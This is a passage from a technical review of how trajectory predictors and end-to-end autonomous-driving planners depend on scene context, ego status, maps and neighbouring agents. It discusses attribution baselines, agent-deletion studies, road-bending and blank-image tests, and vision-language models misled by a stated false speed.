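Sundararajan and Najmi warn that different versions of the Shapley value give very different results for the same model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more generally that every such method relies on assumptions about what an absent input means and what to compare it with. They cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

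The motionless past is an assumption of this kind. Suppose a predictor extrapolates the current speed of a target car driving steadily at 10 metres per second. Given a motionless past, it forecasts that the car stays where it is, and its average error over six seconds is 32.5 metres. Replacing the past with that of a car moving at 6.6 metres per second, the average for moving cars in nuScenes, reduces the error to 11 metres. The measured contribution of the car's past is therefore about three times as large with the first baseline, although the predictor is the same.

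If a car is standing still, the motionless baseline gives its past trajectory no credit, because the replacement is identical to the original. Yet the predictor may be using the car's lack of motion to forecast that it will stay put. *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* (2022) has a similar example, in which a person's height and weight get zero credit because they equal the averages chosen as the baseline.

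The choice also affects the neighbours' values. A neighbour is added before the target agent's past in half of all orders, so half the weight in its Shapley value comes from scenes where the target agent appears to stand still. Suppose that, in the earlier example with the car in front, the error with both inputs were 5 metres instead of 3. The neighbour would be credited with 2 metres when added first and −1 metre when added second, so its Shapley value would be positive, at 0.5 metres, even though removing it would improve the real forecast. Jost and colleagues avoid this by keeping the target agent's past in place throughout.

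Another option is to fill in missing inputs with values that typically accompany the remaining ones. This avoids unrealistic scenes, but it can give credit to inputs that the model never uses, as *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also points out. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten inputs, seven of which had no effect on its output. The fill-in method still gave those seven some credit, while a fixed baseline gave them none. Cars in a queue brake together, so the fill-in method could credit a neighbour even if the predictor ignored neighbours completely. It is therefore safer to test for neglect by cutting the link between the missing inputs and the remaining ones.

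Attention weights, which many predictors already calculate, are a simpler but possibly unreliable guide to which neighbours matter. *TPK* (2025) compares these weights in one predictor with a rule-based estimate of each neighbour's importance. When the estimate wasn't built into the network, the mismatch between the two had a correlation of only 0.03 to 0.13 with the forecast error. Either the rules or the attention weights are a poor guide to importance, but the correlation alone doesn't show which.

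### Rare interactions and causes

The near-zero averages on nuScenes could hide a large benefit in a few scenes. Reducing the error by 0.4 metres in one scene out of 100 would lower the average by only 0.004 metres, too little to show up in an average error of 0.49 metres. Makansi and colleagues don't break down their nuScenes results by difficulty. Context helped Trajectron++ most in the cases Ben-Younes and colleagues ranked as hardest, and some of that benefit may come from the neighbours.

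Makansi and colleagues also caution that a small Shapley value doesn't prove that neighbours have no causal influence on the target agent, because the model may not have learned to use that influence. A driver behind a stationary car has to stop or go round it, whatever the predictor has learned. They argue that where such an influence certainly exists, a value near zero indicates a failure of the model.

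A positive value doesn't prove causal influence either. Suppose two cars in neighbouring lanes approach a red light that is missing from the predictor's input, and one brakes slightly before the other. The first car's braking helps predict the second's, so it receives a positive value, even though both drivers are responding to the light. A predictor that has learned this pattern may wrongly forecast that a car will stop when the car in the next lane brakes to turn into a driveway.

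## Changing the scene and watching the prediction

A simple way to look for this mistake is to delete the car in the next lane from the input and check whether the model still predicts a stop. This kind of change to the input is called a perturbation. Unlike retraining, it tests the network that would run in the car, because the trained model is unchanged. Blanking the camera images given to a model that plans its own car's path is the same kind of test.

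A good predictor changes its forecast only when a change to the scene matters to the target agent. If a stationary car appears in the agent's lane, the forecast should show the agent slowing down or going round it, but removing a parked car from a distant car park should have no effect. Researchers need both checks. A model that ignores neighbours passes the second and fails only the first, while a model that misuses them may change its forecast when the parked car disappears, or predict a path off the road when the lane is blocked.

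The new forecasts are hard to score. If a change to the scene would have made the driver act differently, the recorded path is no longer the right answer, and nobody knows what the driver would have done instead. Deleting an irrelevant agent avoids this problem because the driver would have done the same without it, but someone first has to decide which agents are irrelevant.

### Labelling the agents that matter

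Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, had people label the validation scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The target agent was the self-driving car that recorded the data, because the camera and lidar recordings show the scene only from that car's position. Labellers watched 20-second segments and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian whose presence would affect how a human drove the target car.

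Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as relevant if anyone marked it. Their instructions were to include doubtful cases, because deleting an agent that mattered would spoil the test. About 24% of the relevant agents were marked by only one person. Even under this generous rule, only 13% of the agents in an average scene were relevant. The relevant agents were 28.4 metres from the car on average, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents.

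However, if the car was behind a queue of five others, the labellers had to mark only the one directly in front. The first car in the queue therefore counts as irrelevant, although its braking could help a predictor forecast that the whole queue will slow down. So some of the sensitivity the study measures may be reasonable.

### Deleting agents from Waymo scenes

Roelofs and colleagues tested MultiPath++, which is built on LSTMs, and SceneTransformer and Wayformer, which use attention. They trained some versions to forecast only the recording car and others to forecast all agents, for six models in total. They scored the models by minADE over six paths, averaged over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds.

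An average error can hide the effect of a deletion. If the error rises by 0.2 metres in one scene and falls by 0.2 metres in another, the average stays the same although both forecasts changed. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the change in each scene, ignoring its direction, and averaged that. These are the results of deleting all the irrelevant agents:

| Model | minADE, original scene | minADE, irrelevant agents deleted | Average change per scene | Change as share of original |
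|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 38% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 27% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 26% |
| MultiPath++, all agents | 0.900 m | 0.945 m | 0.226 m | 25% |
| SceneTransformer, all agents | 0.305 m | 0.328 m | 0.081 m | 27% |
| SceneTransformer, all agents, joint forecasts | 0.493 m | 0.504 m | 0.170 m | 34% |

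The last column shows the average size of the change in error per scene, whether up or down, rather than the overall rise in error. For MultiPath++, the change per scene averaged 14 centimetres, while the average error rose by only 5%, or about 2 centimetres. A few very large changes pull the 14-centimetre average up. In most scenes the error changed by less than 10 centimetres, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some by as much as 8 metres. In one of the worst cases, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road once the irrelevant agents were removed.

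The study also tried three other deletions. The changes below are averages over the six models, except in the last column, which appears to be for MultiPath++ alone.

| Agents deleted | Average change per scene | Scenes in which the error fell |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant agents | 0.145 m | 42.7% |
| All irrelevant agents | 0.131 m | 43.0% |
| Random irrelevant agents, as many as there are relevant ones | 0.051 m | 49.6% |
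| All stationary agents | 0.089 m | 51.0% |

Deleting relevant agents changes the forecasts almost three times as much as deleting the same number of irrelevant ones, so the models do distinguish between them to some degree. But a scene contains so many irrelevant agents that deleting all of them changes the forecasts nearly as much as deleting all the relevant ones.

Low sensitivity to deleted agents is not always a good sign. On a measure that directly compares the predicted paths before and after a deletion, Wayformer's predictions changed least both when irrelevant agents were removed and when relevant ones were. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that Wayformer is less sensitive to deletions in general.

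### Why the error can fall without the relevant agents

Deleting the agents that matter most improves the score in 42.7% of scenes, but the score still compares the forecast with the recorded future, which no longer fits the scene after the deletion. Suppose the recording car follows a slow vehicle and covers 30 metres in the next few seconds. With the slow vehicle in its input, a model forecasts 26 metres, which is 4 metres too few. Without it, the model forecasts 32 metres and is only 2 metres off. Yet a driver with an open road might have covered 45 metres. The measured error has halved even though the new forecast is 13 metres short of what would probably have happened in the altered scene.

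The labels probably contribute too, because an agent counted as relevant if it mattered at any time in a 20-second segment. Each test case covers only 9.1 seconds, so some of the deleted agents had no influence during the forecast. When deleting an agent shifts the forecast only slightly, the error is about as likely to fall as to rise.

None of this explains why the error fell in 43.0% of scenes when the irrelevant agents were deleted. The recorded future should still be right in those scenes, so a lower error means that at least one of the six predicted paths came closer to what the driver would do. In one such scene, SceneTransformer did not predict that the car would drive straight on until the irrelevant agents were deleted. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that it had learned an accidental link between the missing path and an irrelevant agent in front of the car.

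### Inferring the road from other agents

A car in a distant car park can affect a forecast. One explanation Roelofs and colleagues suggest is that the models infer where the road is from the other agents instead of from the map. A line of parked cars shows where the kerb is, and stationary cross traffic shows where a side road runs. If a model relies on these signs, it can no longer locate the road when the cars are removed, even though the map is still in its input.

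Their evidence is a handful of scenes in which the forecasts broke traffic rules after a deletion. In one, SceneTransformer forecast a right turn that was far too wide after the stationary cross traffic was deleted. Their interpretation is plausible, but a few selected scenes can't show how common this is.

*Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2022) provides some support from a different model, a predictor for nuScenes that links vehicles, pedestrians and lanes in one graph. Estimates of which links mattered most showed that the model focused strongly on vehicles and pedestrians that took no part in the situation and only marked the edge of the road. The map contained only the centre lines of lanes, so the model may have used these neighbours to infer the road's width, which would be a sensible way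 to fill a gap in the map. This defence is weaker for the models that Roelofs and colleagues tested, because those models had detailed maps.

Overfitting is another likely cause. MultiPath++ began to overfit after 210,000 training steps. In one scene, the deletion hardly affected the version from that point, but the version from a million steps forecast that the car would slow down, even though the road was now emptier. Increasing the training set from 10% to 100% of its full size reduced the average change per scene from 37% of the original error to 25%. Training with randomly deleted agents also reduced sensitivity to deletions somewhat.

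Unfamiliar input probably contributes here too, since removing 87% of the agents leaves a road much emptier than most in the training data. Deleting a few random irrelevant agents keeps the scene fairly normal, and it changed the error by 8 to 16% of its original value, depending on the model. That range is probably a better estimate of how much irrelevant neighbours affect these models than the more widely quoted 25 to 38%.

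### The same labels in 2026

Jost and colleagues repeated the two main deletions on MTR and EDA, using the same labels. The figures are the average change per scene as a share of the original error:

| Model | Relevant agents deleted | Irrelevant agents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 62% | 13% |
| EDA | 73% | 17% |

Deleting the relevant agents had four to five times the effect of deleting the irrelevant ones, whereas the two effects were nearly equal in the 2022 study. Part of the difference may come from Jost and colleagues training on only 20% of the Waymo data. Still, the newer models seem much better at responding to the relevant agents.

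This is compatible with their other finding, that relevant neighbours were only slightly more likely than chance to improve MTR's forecasts, because a neighbour can have a large effect on a forecast without improving it. For example, a cyclist beside the car may change MTR's forecast a lot, but MTR may still mispredict how the driver will react.

*ControlledShifts*, a benchmark from August 2026, combines the deletions with a change in the kind of scene. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) set aside the 15% of their Waymo scenes that had the most irrelevant agents and trained predictors on the rest. They then tested the predictors on the crowded scenes with the irrelevant agents deleted. They also included a blind model as a control, because deleting neighbours can't affect it.

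| Predictor | minADE, ordinary scenes | minADE, crowded scenes after deletion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 4.82 m | 5.13 m | 6% |
| AutoBot | 2.47 m | 3.22 m | 30% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.60 m | 2.17 m | 35% |
| Wayformer | 0.92 m | 1.13 m | 23% |
| MTR | 1.19 m | 1.48 m | 24% |

The blind model's error rose by 6%, so the crowded scenes must be harder in themselves. Its final error rose by 12%, compared with 21 to 27% for the other four models, which suggests that the choice of scenes could account for about half of their increase. In metres, the blind model's average error rose by more than Wayformer's or MTR's. These results are therefore weaker evidence of sensitivity to irrelevant agents than they appear. Testing the same crowded scenes with and without the deletions would be a cleaner comparison.

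### Taking the map away

Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, tested three faults that they had met when running predictors in a real vehicle. The road information could be missing, the system could detect a road user so late that it had only one observation, or the measured heading could be badly wrong. They simulated the last of these with an error of 90 degrees. These are the minADE results on Waymo data:

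| Model | Original | No road information | Late detection | Wrong heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCNN | 1.39 m | 2.93 m (+111%) | 3.96 m (+185%) | 18.74 m (+1,248%) |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 m | 2.30 m (+72%) | 2.49 m (+86%) | 20.70 m (+1,445%) |

Only the case with missing road information tests the use of scene context. The very large errors in the last column arise because both models rotate the whole scene to match the target agent's heading, so a wrong heading misrotates the entire input. Late detection removes motion cues but keeps the map. Some forecasts then left the road, which suggests that the map was not enough to keep them on it without the target agent's history.

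Increases of 72% and 111% are far larger than the gaps of 4 to 8% found by retraining Trajectron++ and AgentFormer without context on nuScenes. Much of the difference comes from unfamiliar input. When Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues trained new versions on the original scenes plus copies without road information, MotionCNN's error without the road dropped from 2.93 metres to 1.59, while its error with the road was 1.35. Most of the original increase therefore came from the model's inexperience with missing roads, and only about 0.24 metres from the missing information.

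MultiPath++'s error without the road dropped from 2.30 metres to 1.81, but its error with the road rose from 1.34 to 1.56. The remaining gap was again about 0.25 metres, or 16%. With or without the extra training, some individual forecasts improved when the road was removed. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may not have learned the correct relationships in the data.

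Carrasco Limeros and colleagues hid lanes and other agents separately from their predictor on nuScenes. These are the minADE values for the best of five paths:

| Share of objects hidden | Lanes hidden | Other agents hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 m | 1.27 m |
| 5% | 1.36 m | 1.30 m |
| 50% | 2.11 m | 1.34 m |
| All | 2.72 m | 1.38 m |

Hiding one lane in twenty harmed the predictions nearly as much as hiding every other agent. The predictor builds each forecast by choosing a route through a graph of lanes, so it depends on them by design. It had no extra training without lanes, and its 2.72-metre error is worse than the 1.88 metres that Trajectron++ achieves with its map on the same benchmark. The larger error therefore probably overstates how much information the lanes contain.

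The example scenes are more reassuring. Hiding a single lane segment barely changed the forecasts. When the researchers hid the whole route the target agent later took, most forecasts showed the agent taking another plausible route, or slowing down and following the vehicle in front.

### Bending the road

In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) changed the shape of the road rather than removing the map. They took scenes from the first version of Argoverse and left the first 5 metres ahead of the target agent unchanged. Beyond that, they shifted every point of the map sideways by an amount that depended on its distance ahead, to make a single bend, two opposite bends or a series of waves. They moved the vehicles in the scene in the same way.

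One of Bahari and colleagues' example bends moves the road sideways by 0.002*d*³ metres, where *d* is the distance into the bend, for the first 10 metres. The road is then 2 metres to the side of its old position and continues at an angle of about 31 degrees to its original direction. To keep the scene drivable, they limited the target agent's speed to √(*μgR*), where *μ* is the friction coefficient (0.7), *g* is gravity and *R* is the tightest radius of the bend. For this bend, the limit is about 9 metres per second. If the recorded car was going faster, they slowed its past trajectory down.

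For each scene and each predictor, they tried 60 alterations and kept the one that sent the most forecast points off the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which at least one point of the forecast was off the road:

| Predictor | Original road | Single bend | Double bend | Waves | Worst of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
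| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Lane-following rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lane-following rule, which steers along the centre of the lane within the limits of vehicle physics, never left the road, so a car could have driven through these scenes. The low off-road rates on the original roads are weak evidence that the networks use the map well, because more than 80% of Argoverse scenarios are straight (Khandelwal, Qi and colleagues, 2020, *What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving*).

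The high percentages come from roads chosen to make each predictor fail, so they don't measure how often it would fail on an ordinary winding road. At the gentlest setting, LaneGCN's forecasts left the road in 8% of scenes instead of 66%. But the failures extend beyond one network. WIMP failed in 61% of the altered scenes where LaneGCN failed, and DATF failed in 82%. Bahari and colleagues also found similarly shaped real streets in New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. They show examples there of LaneGCN's forecast leaving the road, but give no failure rate.

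They suspect that the networks rarely needed the map in training, because the past trajectory usually contained enough information about the future. In the altered scenes, the bend starts after the recorded history ends, so motion cues contain no information about it. One pictured forecast just continues the past movement. Neglect of the map would explain this, but a predictor could also produce a straight path on a bending road for other reasons.

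*Path Diffuser* (2025) describes one of them in a traffic simulator tested on similarly altered roads. One version often generated straight paths that didn't fit the new road, which the paper attributes to a compressed path format that can't express enough different shapes. The full version also generates candidate paths along the lanes and steers its output towards the nearest one, and it stayed on the road better than the competing methods.

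### Putting a car in the way

Some predictors respond sensibly when researchers add something to the scene. WIMP, the predictor from Khandelwal and colleagues, bases each forecast on a chosen lane and uses attention to account for other vehicles. In one scene, the researchers placed a stationary car just beyond a junction, blocking the right turn that the target agent actually took, and WIMP no longer forecast a right turn. In another, they replaced a moving car ahead with a stationary one, and the target agent's predicted speed at the end of a typical forecast dropped from 10.3 to 3.3 metres per second.

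They also gave WIMP a different lane to follow. When that lane ran through other vehicles, the model correctly ignored this part of the map and relied on the target agent's history and the neighbours.

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues ran similar tests on their graph-based predictor. They rerouted a bicycle across the target agent's path and removed the vehicle in front. In eight of the ten forecasts, the agent slowed down sharply to let the bicycle pass, and in the other two it turned right. In another scene, they put a stationary vehicle directly ahead of the agent, and in most forecasts it turned right instead of going straight. However, the agent left the road in two unlikely forecasts and still went straight in the least likely one.

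The models' developers chose these few illustrated scenes, which show that a trained predictor can respond to a blocked lane but not how often it does. WIMP also left the road in 63% of the scenes that Bahari and colleagues altered to make it fail, so a predictor that responds sensibly to a stationary car may not do so to a bend.

### How this fits with near-zero attribution

Makansi and colleagues found that Trajectron++ gained almost nothing from neighbours on nuScenes, while Roelofs and colleagues found that even irrelevant neighbours changed the forecasts on Waymo data. The findings are compatible, partly because Makansi and colleagues measured how much neighbours improve the forecast, not how much they change it. When they removed all neighbours, they reported only the average error. MultiPath++ also looks stable by that measure, since removing the irrelevant neighbours changes its average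 error by 5%.

But the choice of measure is probably not the whole explanation. Trajectron++'s social interaction score was also close to zero, so the model does seem to make little use of its neighbours. This may be partly because it adds up all neighbours of the same type, whereas SceneTransformer and Wayformer can weight each neighbour differently.

The data also differ, because Waymo selected against steady driving when building its dataset. Khandelwal and colleagues retrained WIMP with different inputs on Argoverse, whose scenes were also selected. Its minADE over six paths was 0.95 metres with neither map nor neighbours, 0.85 with the map alone, 0.86 with the neighbours alone and 0.75 with both. Together, the map and neighbours reduced the error by 21%, and they contributed about equally.

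The choice of target agent may matter too. Roelofs and colleagues forecast the motion of the recording car, and because its sensors are centred on it, the data probably include most of the road users that affect it. Makansi and colleagues forecast the motion of other road users, such as a car 60 metres away that may be braking for a pedestrian the sensors never detected. A predictor cannot learn to use a neighbour that is missing from the data.

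Unfamiliar input can exaggerate the effect of a deletion, as the tests without road information show, but it can't create an effect in a model whose output doesn't depend on the deleted objects. The changes that Roelofs and colleagues measured are therefore good evidence that their models use the neighbours. Many of these changes followed the deletion of agents that no labeller thought relevant, so the models' main fault in these tests is misusing context rather than ignoring it.

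The altered roads are a less clear case, because a forecast that runs straight off a bend could mean either that the model ignored the new road or that it used the map badly. Comparing the forecasts before and after the change would help to tell which, since the path wouldn't move at all if the model had ignored the new road. Bahari and colleagues report how often the forecasts left the road, but not how far they moved.

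## The same reliance in models that plan the car's own path

If a model ignores the scene, removing the scene should hardly change its output. Li and colleagues tested this by giving only blank camera images to a model that plans the self-driving car's own path.

End-to-end planners, such as the widely used UniAD and VAD, take in images from cameras around the car and output its path for the next few seconds. Their task is harder than a trajectory predictor's in one respect, because they first have to find the lanes and other vehicles in the images, while a predictor is given a map and a list of tracked objects.

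A planner decides what its car will do, so several paths may be equally good. But training and open-loop testing usually treat the human driver's recorded path as the only right answer. This makes planning much like forecasting, with the car that recorded the data as the target agent.

For models that plan the car's own path, ego status (the car's speed, acceleration and turning state) offers the same shortcut that motion cues offer trajectory predictors, because it already reflects the human driver's response to the scene. It also comes from the car's instruments, which makes it far easier to learn from than pixels.

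### Planning without cameras

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced AD-MLP, a small network that receives just 21 numbers. Twelve describe the car's last four positions and headings, six describe its velocity and acceleration, and three encode a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Its planned paths were on average 0.29 metres from the recorded ones over horizons of up to three seconds, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD. With past positions alone, its error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced the error to 0.49 metres, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35 and adding the command reduced it to 0.29.

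The command reveals part of the path the model has to plan, because it comes from the car's recorded future movement rather than from a navigation system. It is "left" if the car moves more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds. VAD and UniAD also receive such a command. Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP "an impractical toy" and present it as evidence against the benchmark.

Li and colleagues also removed the past positions, because a human driver had produced them and the planners in the comparison didn't use them. The resulting network, Ego-MLP, receives only the current ego status and the command. They also tested UniAD and VAD with and without ego status, along with BEV-Planner, their own simple design, which plans from images without learning to detect objects or lanes.

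They added a new measure, the curb collision rate, which is the share of planned paths that hit a road boundary. These are their averages over horizons of one, two and three seconds:

| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Distance error | Collisions with road users | Curb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
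| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| BEV-Planner | Yes | No | 0.55 m | 0.59% | 4.26% |
| BEV-Planner++ | Yes | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.34% | 3.16% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP, which uses no camera images, matches VAD on distance error and on collisions with road users. UniAD without ego status has about three times Ego-MLP's distance error, and does worse than simply driving straight on at the current speed. Part of UniAD's error may come from inaccurate speed estimates. A planner without ego status has to infer the car's speed from successive images, and an error of 0.5 metres per second puts the planned position 1.5 metres off after three seconds, however well the planner interprets the road.

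Planners with similar distance errors can have different curb collision rates. UniAD with ego status has a larger distance error than Ego-MLP but hits road boundaries about half as often (1.59% against 2.93%), so its cameras do help it stay on the road. BEV-Planner++ has the same distance error as Ego-MLP and a slightly higher curb collision rate, so its cameras seem to add nothing.

Li and colleagues looked inside the BEV-Planner networks and found that the version with ego status responded mostly to the area around and behind the car, while the one without it responded to the road ahead. The version with ego status also trained much faster, as expected if it learned mainly from the easier input.

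Ego status is still a useful input. It lowered both the distance error and the curb collision rate of all three planners, so removing it would worsen every measure in the table. But a planner can reach a top score on distance error without learning much from its cameras.

### How the averages reward ignoring the road

Li and colleagues also trained a version of BEV-Planner to detect lanes. Its distance error was higher than that of the version without lane detection (0.96 metres, up from 0.52), but its curb collision rate was lower (2.60%, down from 3.71%). A developer who chose between the two by distance error would have picked the version that hit curbs more often.

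With lane detection, the rate of collisions with road users rose from 0.40% to 0.91% when driving straight but fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns. The average rate got worse because only 13% of the test cases are turns. Li and colleagues suggest that lane information adds little on a straight road and may even interfere.

Improving one measure can also worsen another. UniAD has an optional last step that shifts the planned path away from other road users. This step cut the rate of collisions with them from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the curb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83% because it ignores where the road ends.

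The collision figures are uncertain because they rest on very few cases. Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference between AD-MLP's 0.19% and VAD's 0.14% is two or three of 4,819 samples. The standard test also counts about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions because it divides the scene into half-metre squares. Li and colleagues used 0.1-metre squares to reduce this problem.

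### Blank images and false speeds

The blank-image test used the version of VAD that receives ego status in its planning stage. Li and colleagues changed either the images or the reported speed, without retraining:

| Change to the input | Distance error | Collisions with road users | Curb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Simulated rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% |
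| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD's object and lane detection failed completely, but its planned path was only 9 centimetres further from the recorded one. That path was still more accurate than the path from a version with working cameras but no ego status in the planning stage, which had an error of 0.72 metres. But without the images, curb collisions rose by half and collisions with road users by almost two thirds. Some of that increase may come from the unfamiliar input, as with the predictors that lost their map.

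The false speeds had a far larger effect. Halving the speed and raising it by half both gave an error of about 3.2 metres, and setting it to zero gave about twice that. This pattern would result if the length of the planned path scaled with the reported speed. The images were intact throughout, and VAD detected objects as well as before. The images also contained enough information to contradict the false speed, since the version of VAD trained without ego status had an error of only 1.25 metres.

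A planner should respond to the car's speed, because a car at 5 metres per second can't get as far in three seconds as one at 10. VAD's training data also contained no false speeds, so nothing in training rewarded checking the speed reading against the images. The test shows which input determines the length of the path, but it doesn't show that VAD drives badly when the speed reading is right. The blank-image result is a bigger problem for the benchmark, because a planner that gets no image of the road still gets a good distance score.

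The last row also shows a weakness of the curb collision rate, which is lowest there even though the plan is the worst. When the reported speed is zero, VAD plans to stay almost where it is, and a car that doesn't move rarely hits a road boundary.

### Auditing one road user at a time

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested which objects a planner responds to, which blanking every camera can't show. It used SparseDrive, another end-to-end planner, and erased the internal features of one detected road user at a time, then reran the planning stage and measured the relative change in the path. A separate rule used each road user's position, speed and type to score whether it could physically affect the car. A vehicle ahead in the same lane scored high, and a parked car well off to the side scored close to zero.

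On 81 nuScenes frames, removing a relevant road user changed SparseDrive's planned path by 4.6% on average, while removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%. SparseDrive therefore uses the scene, and mostly the relevant parts of it. But the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the path by 4.8% on average, about as much as a typical relevant one. Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner is generally sound but occasionally depends on objects that cannot matter.

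This second finding compares a maximum with an average. Each frame has about 50 road users, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of dozens of small effects will be well above the mean even if the effects differ only by chance. The sample is also tiny, since 81 frames at two per second cover about two scenes.

When Guo and colleagues then removed the road users that the audit had flagged, fewer than two per frame, the distance error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They take this small change as proof that distance error doesn't measure what a planner relies on. But the error did rise, so some of the flagged road users may have been informative. Parked cars, for instance, can show where the road runs, as Roelofs and colleagues suggested for predictors.

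To test the audit method against known answers, Guo and colleagues wrote a simple planner that braked for roadside mailboxes and, in sunny scenes, for billboards. The audit found 89% of the cases in which the planner relied on these objects, and 95% of its flags were correct.

### Detecting a hazard and not braking

A planner that drives into an obstacle may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and still planned badly. Cercola and colleagues separated these cases in the planner Alpamayo-1.5 by testing whether the model contains information about the hazard, whether it can produce a safe path at all, and whether the hazard has enough influence on the path the model produces.

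One study used pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. A decoder could detect the obstacle from the model's image features, yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it.

To test whether the model could brake in time, the researchers penalised it for going past a safe stopping point as it generated the path. The penalty used the obstacle's exact position, and the model's weights stayed the same. The share of paths that ran into the obstacle fell to 14.5%. In all the remaining cases, the obstacle was at 8 metres, where a car or truck left no room to stop. The model could therefore plan a stop, but usually didn't without the penalty.

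Ego status had much more influence than the cameras. On 120 real clips, removing the car's motion history had about ten times as much effect on the path's forward distance as blanking the cameras did. On another 120 clips with roadworks, dense pedestrian traffic and other unusual events, the ratio was about twelve. The cameras had relatively more influence on the path's sideways position. VAD seems to follow a similar pattern, since a false speed changed the length of its paths and blank images made more of them run into the road boundary.

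Alpamayo-1.5 also writes out its reasoning before it plans, and this reasoning had even less effect on the plan. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

They found that across 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object (0.01). This result is weaker than it looks because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb and none required braking, so a good planner would also have ignored how far away they were.

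The failure persisted when the model drove in simulation and could correct itself as it approached the car in front. In 24 scenes, that car stopped and the model had to brake to avoid hitting it. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second more than when the car drove on, but still hit it in 13 scenes. With the added penalty, the model didn't hit the car in any of the scenes.

Unlike the blank-image test, these experiments can distinguish a planner that never detects a hazard from one that detects it but hardly uses it to plan the path. Better cameras or more training in object detection should help the first planner but probably won't help the second. A high detection score is therefore no evidence that the car will stop, and neither is a written explanation that names the hazard correctly. The decoder's results are also limited because it can find information that the planning stage can't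 easily use.

Removing ego status isn't enough to fix the problem. Cercola and colleagues also tested VaVAM, a planner that works from video without ego status. Fewer of its planned paths ran into obstacles, but in simulation it collided as often as Alpamayo-1.5 in the same scenes and left the road in most runs.

### Language models given a false speed

Developers increasingly build planners on vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) tested whether such models check a stated speed against the images. They gave ten models front-camera images from nuScenes and asked whether the car was stopped, moving slowly or moving at a moderate speed, and which of these it should be doing three seconds later.

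Stating the correct speed in the prompt helped a great deal. Qwen3-VL, one of the better models, improved from 40.9% to 82.0% on current speed, where random guessing scores 33.3%. When the prompt stated a speed from a wrong class, the median score of six models fell to 11% for current speed and 19% for future speed. A model that always copied the false speed would score zero on current speed, so these models mostly copied it.

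The models did not correct the error from the images, which is a problem for any planner built on such a model. Their reliance on the prompt is understandable, since it states the speed as a fact and most of them had no special training for driving.

The models' internal features encoded the current speed more accurately than their written answers did. In three of the models, a simple decoder estimated the speed from these features with an average error of about 5 km/h, whereas the written answers were off by 10 to 17 km/h. This is a milder form of the gap in Alpamayo-1.5, where the information is present but barely affects the output.

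When the models weren't told the car's current speed, the best one's written predictions of future speed were off by 10.6 km/h. Always guessing the same typical speed did about as well, at 10.7 km/h, while assuming that the car keeps its current speed was off by only 4.1 km/h. That last rule used the true current speed, which the models had to estimate from images, but its smaller error shows how much knowing the current speed helps in predicting future speed.

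In *EgoDyn-Bench*, Schäfer, Gao and colleagues (2026) found much the same in more than 20 models, including some built for driving. The models answered questions about the car's own motion, such as whether it was braking or turning, from three-second clips. They often did worse than classical geometric methods that track how the image shifts. Their answers became much more consistent when the prompt also described the car's trajectory in text.

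### Images only against ego status only

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PixelPilot*, compared three planners built on vision-language models by withholding one kind of input at a time. These are the average distance errors on nuScenes:

| Planner | Images only | Ego status only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDrive | 1.98 m | 0.36 m | 0.33 m |
| Impromptu-VLA | 2.39 m | 0.36 m | 0.30 m |
| PixelPilot | 0.71 m | 0.90 m | 0.30 m |

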